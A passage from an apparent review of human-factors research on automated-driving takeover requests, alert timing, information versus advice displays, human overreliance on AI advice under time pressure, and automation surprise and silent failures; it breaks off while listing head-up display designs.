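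Confusing an information cue with a takeover request is dangerous. A driver who mistakes information for a request may grab the wheel and switch off automation that was working properly, while one who makes the opposite mistake may keep playing a game as the car reaches conditions it can't handle. Pandey used vibration alone partly because takeover requests usually combine several senses, which should make the two easier to distinguish. He told participants that requests might occur, but none did, so the experiment did not test whether people would confuse them.

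### A scent that arrives late

Smell is an unlikely choice for an urgent signal because air has to carry it to the driver and it lingers afterwards. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used peppermint scent to supplement a beep, which always signalled the takeover request. Their 18 participants sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before each takeover. The beep sounded alone, at the same moment as a hidden experimenter was told to spray the scent, or 3 seconds after that instruction.

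| Arrangement | Noticed the scent | Mean takeover time | Collisions | Annoyance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 0 of 12 | 3.78 s | 6 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Spray with the beep | 8 of 13 | 3.18 s | 7 of 13 | 3.09 |
| Spray 3 seconds earlier | 2 of 8 | 2.12 s | 3 of 8 | 3.86 |

The early spray appears to have made drivers faster, but only two of those eight drivers reported smelling it. The average takeover times come from just 9, 11 and 6 takeovers. Equipment problems left only 33 of the 54 planned trials usable, and each arrangement was always tested with its own version of the driving scenario. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore do not claim that the scent caused any of these differences.

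The peppermint scent also probably came too late to help most drivers react, though it may have made the experience less annoying. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about 3 seconds after the spray. When the experimenter sprayed at the beep, it would have reached many drivers at about the time they were already steering or braking. Scent might be more useful for keeping drivers alert beforehand, and an earlier study of 60 people tested peppermint on drivers waking from light sleep.

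### When an early notice helps

Sound and vibration allow much better control over timing, so they suit two-stage signals, which tell the driver first to prepare and then to act. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested how far apart the stages should be. While 32 young drivers played Tetris on a phone, a voice said "attention please", then "take over please" 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later. The car was travelling at 100 km/h, and the second message always came 7 seconds before it would reach an obstacle.

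| Gap between messages | Hand on wheel, after first message | Takeover time, after second message | First message to control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.3 s | 1.52 s | 4.5 s |
| 5 s | 3.6 s | 1.15 s | 6.2 s |
| 7 s | 4.4 s | 1.25 s | 8.3 s |
| 9 s | 5.4 s | 1.52 s | 10.5 s |

With the 3-second gap, the second message came before the average driver had a hand on the wheel, which may explain the slower takeover. Drivers also rated their situation awareness lowest in that condition. With the 9-second gap, their attention may have drifted again. The researchers recommend 5 seconds, but takeover time differed by less than 0.4 seconds between the best and worst gaps. Peak acceleration did not differ significantly, and nobody crashed.

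Every driver in that experiment got two messages, so it cannot show whether two stages are better than one. Ma and Zhang compared one stage with two and found that two stages led to better situation awareness, less stress and better takeovers. In an experiment summarised in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), drivers braked sooner when a sound alerted them 20 seconds before the request. But an early notice also gives drivers more time. To separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of having two stages, researchers would have to compare the two-stage design with a single request given at the moment of the first notice.

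Two-stage warnings make most sense when the car can predict the takeover well in advance, as with the motorway exits studied in *When there is no rush to take over*. A single request up to 60 seconds ahead gives drivers plenty of time, but *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* warns that it can make them misjudge the urgency. A later, stronger signal can show them when to act. If the car detects an obstacle only 7 seconds ahead, though, a 3-second "attention please" stage leaves the driver 4 seconds after the actual takeover request.

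### Who is left out

A takeover request that relies on sound excludes many people who can legally drive. Chu and colleagues cite a study of 65,533 heavy-vehicle drivers, more than a quarter of whom had some hearing loss. Drivers with normal hearing may also miss a chime if they are wearing noise-cancelling headphones.

Their own experiment simulated hearing loss by having half of the participants wear earplugs under headphones that played white noise. These participants' takeovers did not differ significantly from those of the other half. This is encouraging, but the signals contained no sound for them to miss, and groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest difference. People who have been deaf for years may also scan the road differently from someone who has just put in earplugs.

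Signals that rely on other senses can fail for other groups of people. Some participants in Chu and colleagues' study had trouble feeling the seat vibrate, while others found the vibration strong. Drivers who do not know the language cannot understand a spoken alert. Wang, Luo and colleagues screened volunteers for colds, allergies and asthma before exposing them to peppermint, but a carmaker cannot screen everyone who will drive its cars.

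Using several senses helps only if a driver who lacks one of them still notices the takeover request in time. UN Regulation No. 157 allows 4 seconds before the car must add a warning that the driver can feel, so a deaf driver looking at a tablet may notice nothing until then. At 130 km/h, the car travels 144 metres in those 4 seconds.

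## Information or advice: what a message should say under a deadline

A chime or a vibration makes the driver look up, but it doesn't help her choose between braking and changing lane. The car can help by giving her information, such as which lane is free, or by advising her which manoeuvre to make. Advice leaves her less to work out, so it should be faster to use. Information gives her a better chance of noticing that the car is wrong, if she has time to use it.

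### The carpet and the arrow

Eriksson and colleagues compared both kinds of message in a simulator experiment published in 2018. Each of the 25 drivers took control of the car six times with each of four displays: the seat vibration alone, and the vibration with the sphere, with the carpet or barrier, and with the arrow. Approaching cars blocked the left lane in half of the takeovers, and the driver had room to change lanes in the other half.

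| | Vibration only | Sphere | Carpet or barrier | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane occupied: waited for the cars to pass | 77% | 79% | 85% | 84% |
| Left lane free: changed lane ahead of the cars | 96% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Left lane free: braked unnecessarily | 12% | 33% | 3% | 7% |
| Left lane free: median time to look at the road | 1.42 s | 1.59 s | 1.47 s | 1.43 s |
| Left lane free: median time to change lane | 6.97 s | 6.65 s | 5.54 s | 5.54 s |

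Drivers looked up after about 1.5 seconds whichever display they had, but the carpet and the arrow helped afterwards. When the lane was free, both displays let drivers change lane 1.4 seconds sooner than the vibration alone, and a car at 110 km/h covers 44 metres in that time. When the lane was occupied, dangerous lane changes fell from about 23% of takeovers to about 15%. That is a difference of only five or six takeovers in 75, and the researchers report no significance test for it.

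Drivers shown the sphere braked unnecessarily in a third of the takeovers where the lane was free. The sphere marked the slow vehicle without showing what to do about it, and some drivers may have read it as a sign of danger. The order of the takeovers may also have contributed, because it was irregular only with the sphere. With the other three displays, the two situations strictly alternated, so an attentive driver could guess which came next.

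The arrow made drivers brake sooner and harder than the barrier did, but otherwise the two displays performed almost equally well. Information can therefore be as quick to use as advice if the car draws it on the road where the driver is already looking. A green carpet is an easy case, though, because it needs almost no interpretation, and a map of nearby traffic would probably take longer to use.

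Every overlay in the experiment was correct, so the experiment did not test what drivers would do if an arrow pointed into an occupied lane. About 70 metres after the request in the braking situation, drivers with the arrow turned their heads less than drivers with only the vibration. They may have been looking at the arrow instead of checking the left lane, which is a possible concern because that check would be their only protection against a wrong arrow.

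### Scoring a driver's response to advice

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied advice that might be wrong. To score a driver's decision without waiting to see whether it led to a crash, they based the score on what drivers themselves think is at stake.

They surveyed 315 people in China about three tasks: avoiding a collision at a junction, overtaking a slow vehicle and choosing a route. For each combination of the car's suggestion and the driver's choice, people rated the gain or loss from −10 to 10, assuming that the suggestion was correct. The ends of the scale stood for extreme outcomes, such as causing or saving a death. The average ratings for the collision task were:

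| | Car correctly suggests avoiding | Car correctly suggests carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver carries on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The Actual Achieved Gain (AAG) combines these ratings with the car's accuracy, p:

AAG = Σ [p × PG + (1 − p) × PG′]

PG is the perceived gain from the driver's choice if the suggestion is right. PG′ is the perceived gain from the same choice if the opposite suggestion would have been right. The sum runs over all the driver's decisions. The Optimal Perceived Gain (OPG) is the highest total that any set of choices could have achieved:

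OPG = max Σ [p × PG + (1 − p) × PG′]

Suppose a car that is right 90% of the time suggests carrying on. A driver who carries on scores 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10. A driver who avoids anyway scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78, so following the suggestion is better. If the car is right only 60% of the time, carrying on scores 0.08 and avoiding scores 2.38. The best policy is then to avoid, no matter what the car suggests.

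By these ratings, a message that the way is clear is worth following if it is right more than 79% of the time, while the threshold for a suggestion to avoid a hazard is only 21%. A car therefore needs to be much more accurate to tell a driver that the way is clear than to tell her to avoid a hazard.

### Decisions with and without a time limit

Zhang and colleagues then ran two simulator studies with 54 people each. Participants watched a drive on a monitor, heard the car's accuracy and later its suggestion, and pressed a key to choose. In the first study, they had unlimited time and the car's stated accuracy was 60%, 90% or 99%. Their scores averaged 15.4% below the optimum. In the second study, the accuracy was always 90%, and scores were 24.4% below the optimum when people had 2.5 seconds to answer, 38.4% below with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% below with half a second.

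The researchers conclude that people decide rationally if they have more than about 3.5 seconds. But 3.5 seconds is the average time people took with no time limit, and the longest limit tested was 2.5 seconds. The results show gradual improvement with more time but do not establish a threshold. A driver would also need longer than these figures suggest, because the clock in the timed study started only when the spoken suggestion had finished, and participants were already watching the screen with a key under their fingers.

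In Zhang and colleagues' study, the effect of time pressure varied by task. With half a second to answer, people chose the cautious option more often when overtaking or choosing a route, but followed the car's suggestion more often in the collision task. One participant reported having "no time to think but to press what I hear". The researchers nevertheless describe the effect as a retreat to simple, cautious choices regardless of the car's advice.

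At 90% accuracy, following the car is the best policy in all three tasks, so following it more often should have raised scores in the collision task. Yet the researchers report that shorter time limits widened the gap in every task, and the reason is not clear from the published averages.

### Whether perceived gain is the right standard

The ratings measure what people feel is at stake, which may differ from what would happen on the road. People gave an average rating of −3.96 to carrying on when the car correctly warns of a collision, less than halfway to the end of the scale. If that rating were −10, the car would have to be right at least 86% of the time, instead of 79%, before a driver should follow its suggestion to carry on.

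The overtaking ratings are harder to accept because, as printed, overtaking when the car correctly advises against it scores +0.55, while waiting when the car correctly advises overtaking scores −2.74. Under these values, the optimal response to a car that is right 60% of the time is to overtake even when the car advises against it. The table's rows and columns may have been swapped. If they were not, the scoring behind the "optimum" in this task favors saving time over avoiding a crash.

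A more basic problem is that the formula leaves out everything the driver can see. Suppose a car that is right 90% of the time suggests carrying on, but the driver notices a lorry approaching and brakes. This is the right decision, but her score falls from 2.10 to 0.78. With accurate systems, a high score mostly means that the driver obeyed. The measure is a poor basis for choosing between information and advice because it gives no credit for catching an error, which is the main benefit of information.

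Zhang and colleagues point out that the scores correlate strongly with correct decisions, at 0.77 in the untimed study. Some of this correlation is built in, because when a car is usually right, following it raises both the score and the share of correct decisions.

They also used the scores to decide when to sound an alert. Three beeps came before the car's suggestion in situations where earlier participants had scored badly, which were overtaking and route choices with 1.5 seconds or less. Participants' scores reached 79% of the optimum with these selective beeps, 41% when the beeps came every time and 29% with no beeps. The score nearly doubled between constant and selective beeps, but correct decisions were only 4% more frequent, so the score is a weak guide to safety. With only eight participants, each making 12 decisions per condition, the study is also too small to show that the alerts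 work.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Other experiments have tested how people use AI advice under a deadline in tasks where researchers know the right answer. These tasks usually take longer than a takeover, but they let researchers directly measure overreliance, which means following wrong advice.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. Participants had to read rules and choose the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but workable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a symptom as its reason. Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. Participants earned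 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for an inferior one.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, with or without two on-screen timers. One timer counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per puzzle, which people could exceed.

| When the advice appeared | Timers | Average score | Time per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
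| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

Overreliance here includes accepting the inferior medicines. Without timers, it made little difference when the advice appeared. With timers, people who saw the advice immediately were 14 seconds faster per puzzle but accepted far more bad advice. Their average score was not significantly lower, presumably because they also accepted good advice more readily.

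Immediate advice is clearly better for working through a queue. A person who takes 41 seconds per puzzle completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points, while one who takes 55 seconds completes about 22 and earns about 17. But the average score weights every mistake equally. If one wrong medicine could kill the patient, the extra overreliance might matter more than the time saved.

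An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute periods with and without timers, and found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. However, people who had worked with timers kept up the faster pace after the timers were removed, so Swaroop and colleagues assigned each person to only one condition in the main experiment. Studies that switch the same people between working with and without time pressure may underestimate its effect.

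### People who rely too much

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants at the midpoint into "overreliers" and others. People who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. Only the others scored higher with AI advice than both people alone and the AI alone. Some of this difference follows from the grouping itself, because accepting bad advice lowers the score. However, the pattern largely held when the researchers formed the groups from the first half of the session and measured scores in the second.

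On hard puzzles with timers, making overreliers (people who rely too much on advice) answer before seeing the advice raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. The others were about equally accurate either way and faster when the advice came at once. A system could therefore delay its advice only for overreliers facing a hard problem, although this comes from an exploratory analysis and nobody has tested such a system here.

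Recognising an overrelier would be difficult in a car. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely, so the system would have to learn from a person's responses to bad advice. A driver who gets an urgent takeover request once in several months would provide almost no data. Varying the advice can also change how people use it. Without timers, people who got advice on only some puzzles overrelied on immediate advice more than people who always got it, but this difference disappeared with timers.

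### Anchoring on whatever comes first

Psychologists explain why people accept more bad advice when hurried by pointing to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one encounters. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, so a person who runs out of time stops too soon. In an evidence accumulation model, an anchor would correspond to a starting point closer to the advised choice.

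*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more time makes people less likely to anchor on an AI's prediction. The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, then showed them 36 cases with an AI prediction. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. People had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. Their disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10%, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree with any prediction.

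The size of the effect is uncertain. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the estimated rise in disagreement was between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points per second. The researchers had also encouraged trust by saying the AI was 85% accurate, when only 58% of the predictions in the test were right.

In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues withheld from the AI some facts about the students that participants could see. One group got 25 seconds when the AI was unsure of its prediction and 10 seconds when it was confident. The extra time did not overcome people's anchoring on the AI's prediction. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, people given 25 seconds were right 62% of the time without its advice and 38% of the time with it. Telling people that the AI's confidence was low raised the latter figure to 44%.

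Extra time alone therefore does little to protect people from bad advice. Advice helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Every group, including the one without advice, was right about 61% or 62% of the time overall. When an answer is uncertain, it may be better for the system to show only the evidence.

Anchoring may also explain some results that seem to contradict each other. Cao and co-workers (2023) studied people who answered first and then saw advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, giving people less time before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, while giving them less time after the advice usually reduced it. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, describes the research differently, reporting that people rely on AI more when they have had little time to observe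 the situation beforehand, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards.

Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer could explain much of the conflict. If the advice comes first, a hurried person has little time to move away from it, so she relies on it more. If she answers first, she anchors on her own answer and hurry makes her keep it, so she follows less advice, both good and bad. An experiment that varied both the order and the time allowed at each step could test this.

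Experts are also susceptible. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone at first and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate. In each round, half of the images had a time limit. One way to measure the pull of the advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

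An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would have given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Across the experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

In about 7% of the estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI and got the answer wrong. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies that disagree about whether time pressure raises or lowers reliance on automation, so the effect probably depends on the task.

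### Explanations under a deadline

An explanation can give people both advice and a way to check it, but it takes time to read and may persuade them without helping them find errors.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone get this right only about 55% of the time. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third saw a written explanation from ChatGPT.

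Every participant worked under three kinds of pressure. In the first, they earned $0.50 for each correct answer. In the second, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer. In the third, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. Written explanations improved both rates when people had no time limit and no money to lose. Adding either pressure cancelled this benefit, and the 30-second limit significantly lowered both rates in the group that had these explanations. Time pressure also slightly lowered overall accuracy. The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but did not make them noticeably more accurate.

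People took about 20 seconds on average and had 10 to spare before the deadline, so feeling hurried probably did more harm than the lack of time. One participant reported simply going along with the AI in the timed cases. A countdown on a takeover display could have the same effect on a driver who has enough time to check.

ChatGPT's explanations also had little to do with how the AI had reached its answer, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whichever label the AI gave. It could produce a plausible reason for either label. Such an explanation can make advice more convincing but cannot reveal that the advice is wrong. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, people could check the stated symptom against the rules on the screen.

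Persuasive explanations can also slow decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare AI prediction with explanations written by a large language model. The explanations changed how much people relied on the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. The most persuasive explanations led to the slowest answers, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

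An explanation is useful to a driver with seconds to act if she can check it at a glance. If the message is "Car on your left," she knows where to look. "Lane change not recommended because of traffic conditions" takes longer to read and gives her nothing specific to verify.

### When to advise and when to inform

Whether a driver should act on advice at once or check it first depends on what the check would achieve. Let q be the accuracy of the advice. Checking catches a share c of the wrong advice, and each catch avoids a harm L. It also leads the driver to reject a share r of the right advice, which costs M each time, and the delay costs D. The value of checking is then

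(1 − q) × c × L − q × r × M − D

Suppose a driver who checks the advice catches half of the wrong advice and wrongly rejects 5% of the right advice. Following wrong advice carries a loss of 100 units, and rejecting right advice carries a loss of 20. The delay from checking adds a loss of 1 unit if she has plenty of time and 10 if she has very little.

| Accuracy of the advice | Value of checking with plenty of time | Value of checking with very little time |
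|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 3.1 | −5.9 |
| 99% | −1.5 | −10.5 |

In this invented example, a driver given 90% accurate advice should check it if she has time and act at once if she does not. At 99% accuracy, checking loses more than it gains whether or not she has time. If following wrong advice did ten times as much harm, though, checking 99% accurate advice would bring a net gain of 3.0 units with plenty of time, but still a net loss of 6.0 with very little.

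Checks are also less effective when people hurry. If a driver with very little time caught a quarter of the errors, checking would lose 0.6 units even when the advice was only 60% accurate. A system that inaccurate should not recommend a manoeuvre to someone who has no time to check it.

Rastogi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the benefit of extra time. With 25 seconds instead of 10, people rejected 19 more of every 100 reversed predictions. If the same gain applied to advice that is 90% accurate, the extra 15 seconds would prevent 19 errors in every 1,000 decisions. If the advice were 99% accurate, they would prevent about two, and few drivers could take 15 more seconds to decide in either case.

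Direct advice is most justified when the advised action would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. Gentle braking usually does little harm, so a car's warning system can reasonably advise it on moderate evidence. A driver who trusts a wrong lane-change arrow may steer into another vehicle, so the system should require much stronger evidence before recommending a lane change, or should show the lane and let the driver look. The ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected are consistent with this, with thresholds of 21% for a suggestion to avoid and 79% for a suggestion to carry on.

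However, showing information still requires accurate sensors. If the car fails to detect a motorcycle in the left lane, it will wrongly show a green carpet there, just as it would wrongly show a green arrow. The carpet is safer than the arrow only if it leads the driver to look at the lane. Displaying each vehicle the car has detected would make the omission easier to spot and could also help with silent failures, but it would take longer to read than a carpet.

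The time available also limits when advice can appear. Asking people to answer first reduced overreliance in the puzzles but added 14 seconds to each one. A driver with 7 seconds to respond cannot do that, but a dispatcher with a minute might choose an ambulance before seeing the software's ranking. The closest equivalent in a car would be to show the state of the lanes when the takeover request begins, then add an arrow a second or two later if the driver has not acted. None of these experiments tested that sequence, and a late arrow could interrupt a driver who had already made the right choice.

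## When the system behaves unexpectedly

A takeover request alerts the driver that she has to act. When the automation instead does something she did not expect, or does nothing when she expected it to act, she has to work out for herself what is happening. The table sorts this unexpected behaviour into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | What the driver must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Action without a visible cause | The car brakes hard on an empty road | Whether there is a hazard she has not seen |
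| Wrong or unexplained message | A warning shows a pedestrian where there is none | Whether to believe the warning |
| Missed change of mode | The steering assistance switches off but the speed control stays on | Which parts of the driving are now hers |
| Silent failure | The car keeps driving towards a stopped vehicle | That anything is wrong |

Drivers easily notice sudden braking but have trouble correcting it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which an emergency braking system braked for no reason. Of the 32 drivers, 25 could not override it by pressing the accelerator. Those 25 included at least nine of the 16 drivers who had received the kind of information that car manuals give. Some may have held back because they thought the car might have detected something they could not see.

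In another part of the experiment, the steering assistance reached its limits in a bend. All of the drivers entered the oncoming lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel.

### Automation surprise and mode confusion

Aviation researchers studied these problems long before cars could steer themselves. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) use simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to explain why autopilots sometimes surprised trained airline crews. They call it an automation surprise when the automation acts, or fails to act, in a way the crew did not expect.

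Well before the autopilot surprises the crew, what they think it will do no longer matches what it is set to do, often without anyone noticing. The crew carries on until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's movement and seldom from the displays. By then they might have little time to recover.

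Many of these gaps involve modes, which are settings that change how a system responds to the same input. A person makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. For example, a driver might let go of the wheel because she thinks the car is steering, when only its speed control is on. Her mistaken belief about the mode is called mode confusion. She may not have chosen the mode herself, because some systems change mode on their own in response to sensor readings or to an input she meant for something else.

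Drivers can accidentally switch off automation in cars already on the road. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with drivers, one of whom found it "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while showing the car that their hands were on the wheel. A check meant to keep the driver involved can therefore switch off the automated steering, and if the driver doesn't notice, nobody is steering the car.

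According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback. Most of the cockpits they studied displayed the current mode as a small label. One pilot said changes could sneak in unless you stared at the label. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. Their model was the moving map, which shows the aircraft's position and the route ahead in one picture.

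They also wanted automation to indicate when it was having difficulty. An autopilot can compensate for ice on the wings without any sign until it runs out of control authority, and then the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A human co-pilot would have mentioned the extra effort. A car could likewise show that its steering is close to its limit before it enters a bend. An alarm with a single threshold tends to sound too early or too late, so Woods and Sarter suggest feedback that builds up gradually.

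Their evidence shows a recurring pattern but does not establish how common it is, and they note that most of these breakdowns had no serious consequences. Researchers also disagree about how to explain the breakdowns. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts a model that judges an individual's thinking against a norm with one in which people and equipment make sense of a situation together. The first model leads naturally to training pilots to monitor modes better, while the second leads to redesigning how the crew and the automation work together. Woods and Sarter's recommendations are closer to the second.

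### Surprise, confusion and frustration

Unlike airline pilots, who can train on each type of aircraft, most people learn about a car's automation by using it. One idea is for the car to detect from a person's face or voice that its behaviour has puzzled or annoyed her, and then explain or correct it. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and BMW, tested whether different kinds of unexpected behaviour cause reactions that a car could tell apart.

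Thirty people aged 18 to 84 played a word-search game on a tablet in a simulated self-driving car. Now and then, a prompt interrupted the game to have them request music or order food by voice, or the car alerted them about the drive. In each task, the system behaved correctly twice, then unexpectedly once, then correctly again. The researchers designed the unexpected behaviour to cause one of three reactions. Surprise here means a feeling, unlike the mathematical measures of surprise used to time drivers' responses.

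| Task | Meant to surprise | Meant to confuse | Meant to frustrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Plays an artist with a very similar name | Plays an unrelated artist | Refuses, and keeps tuning to radio channels that play no songs |
| Food | Adds an unexpected delivery fee | Orders the wrong food | Keeps failing and asks the person to try again |
| Alert | Comes early, but the reason soon becomes clear | Shows an object that is not there | Is wrong, with a repeated voice message that the person cannot turn off |

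After each interaction, people rated from 1 to 7 how unexpected, confusing and frustrating the behaviour was. They clearly noticed when something had gone wrong. But their ratings of the behaviour meant to confuse and the behaviour meant to frustrate differed significantly only for frustration, not for unexpectedness or confusion.

Both also scored higher on all three ratings than the behaviour meant to surprise, so people found that behaviour the least unexpected of the three. A similar-sounding artist or an extra fee is a small error with an obvious explanation. The three conditions may differ mainly in how badly the system failed, in which case the ratings would reflect degrees of annoyance more than three separate states. The sizes of the differences are hard to judge because the figures printed with the comparisons are probably test statistics. They run as high as 9.98, which is impossible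 for a difference on a seven-point scale.

Facial movements, which software measured in video from a camera near the steering wheel, distinguished the conditions somewhat better. Blinking, tightening of the eyelids and raising of the upper lip differed between surprise and confusion, and several measures differed between frustration and each of the other two. However, some of the strongest signals were parted lips and a dropped jaw, which also occur when people talk. The frustrating tasks made people repeat their commands, so speech or the longer interaction may explain part of the difference.

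These differences are averages, and some people reacted only slightly or not at all. Ngo and colleagues did not test how often software could correctly identify one person's state from one event, which is what a car would need to do. They also recorded voices and heart rates, but the published analysis covers only the ratings and the faces.

If a car could tell confusion, frustration and surprise apart, it might respond to each differently. Ngo and colleagues suggest explaining the system's actions to a confused person. For a frustrated person, they suggest offering alternatives, changing the behaviour or learning from the person's feedback. A surprised person may need nothing, because the reason soon becomes clear. Mixing up confusion and frustration could lead to an unhelpful response, since someone who has asked for the same song four times probably does not want to hear why the system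 keeps choosing the weather channel.

All of this suits music and food orders better than hazards. The people in the study were not responsible for driving, and a minute's delay would have harmed nobody. When a driver is heading for an obstacle, the car has no time to read her face and compose an explanation, and her face will show no reaction if she has not noticed the problem.

### Crashing with eyes on the road

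A silent failure is the most dangerous of the four kinds because the car gives no signal that anything is wrong. Researchers distinguish it from a system limitation, a situation the car cannot handle according to its manual, such as an object lying in the lane. In both cases, the driver sees the car carry on without a warning.

Watching the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier set of experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Among the 76 drivers whose car did nothing to avoid the object, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on it. They had all been told about the system's limitations, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road.

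*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed videos of the same 76 drivers. The cars were travelling at up to 70 km/h. The object came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it. The lead vehicle then hid it from about 8 seconds until about 3 seconds before, when it was 60 metres away. Hard braking from 70 km/h takes about 24 metres, so a driver who waited for the object to reappear had just under 2 seconds to start braking.

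Requiring 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference to how they responded or how often they crashed, though groups of 30 and 46 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Drivers who crashed were slower at every step, from the first visible sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. A car that waited until the driver looked surprised before helping would therefore react latest for the drivers who most needed help.

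Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. In interviews and questionnaires after the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though they had learned otherwise beforehand. All of them also reported high trust that the automation would handle the conflict. But they gave these answers after crashing, when they had a reason to say they had relied on the automation.

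Evidence from before the crash partly supports this account. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) describes an algorithm built from the behaviour of 54 of these drivers over the whole drive. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary of the analysis, drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead less, stared at the centre of the road, or responded slowly to attention reminders. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had looked at the road ahead less. They were looking at the object when it mattered, but many had paid less attention during the previous half hour.

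Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, studied a simpler case in a simulator. The car ahead braked, and adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe gap, failed to respond. Drivers braked later than they did with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic. They also braked later when the situation was less critical.

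The researchers compared two evidence accumulation models of the delay. In one, evidence builds up more slowly because a driver who is only monitoring is less alert. In the other, the driver predicts how the automation will respond, so the image of the car ahead counts as evidence only when it grows more than she expected. This second model, a mathematical version of expectation mismatch, implies that a driver can be fully alert and still brake late, because at first a failing system looks just like one that is about to brake.

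Later work also found that people react later when supervising automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers began to manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, at Level 2 than when driving themselves. Announcing a failure may not be enough to make people act. In the simulated automated car in *Under pressure*, nine drivers resumed control after an announced failure and six after a silent one, in which the turn signals stopped working. The difference was not significant.

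### Showing what the car detects and plans

If drivers crash because they expect the car to act, a display could correct that expectation by showing what the car has detected and where it is about to go. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested such displays with 48 drivers in a motion simulator. They divided the drivers into four groups of 12, each with a different head-up display:

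- nothing added to the view
- boxes with labels around the road users and objects the car had detected
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin
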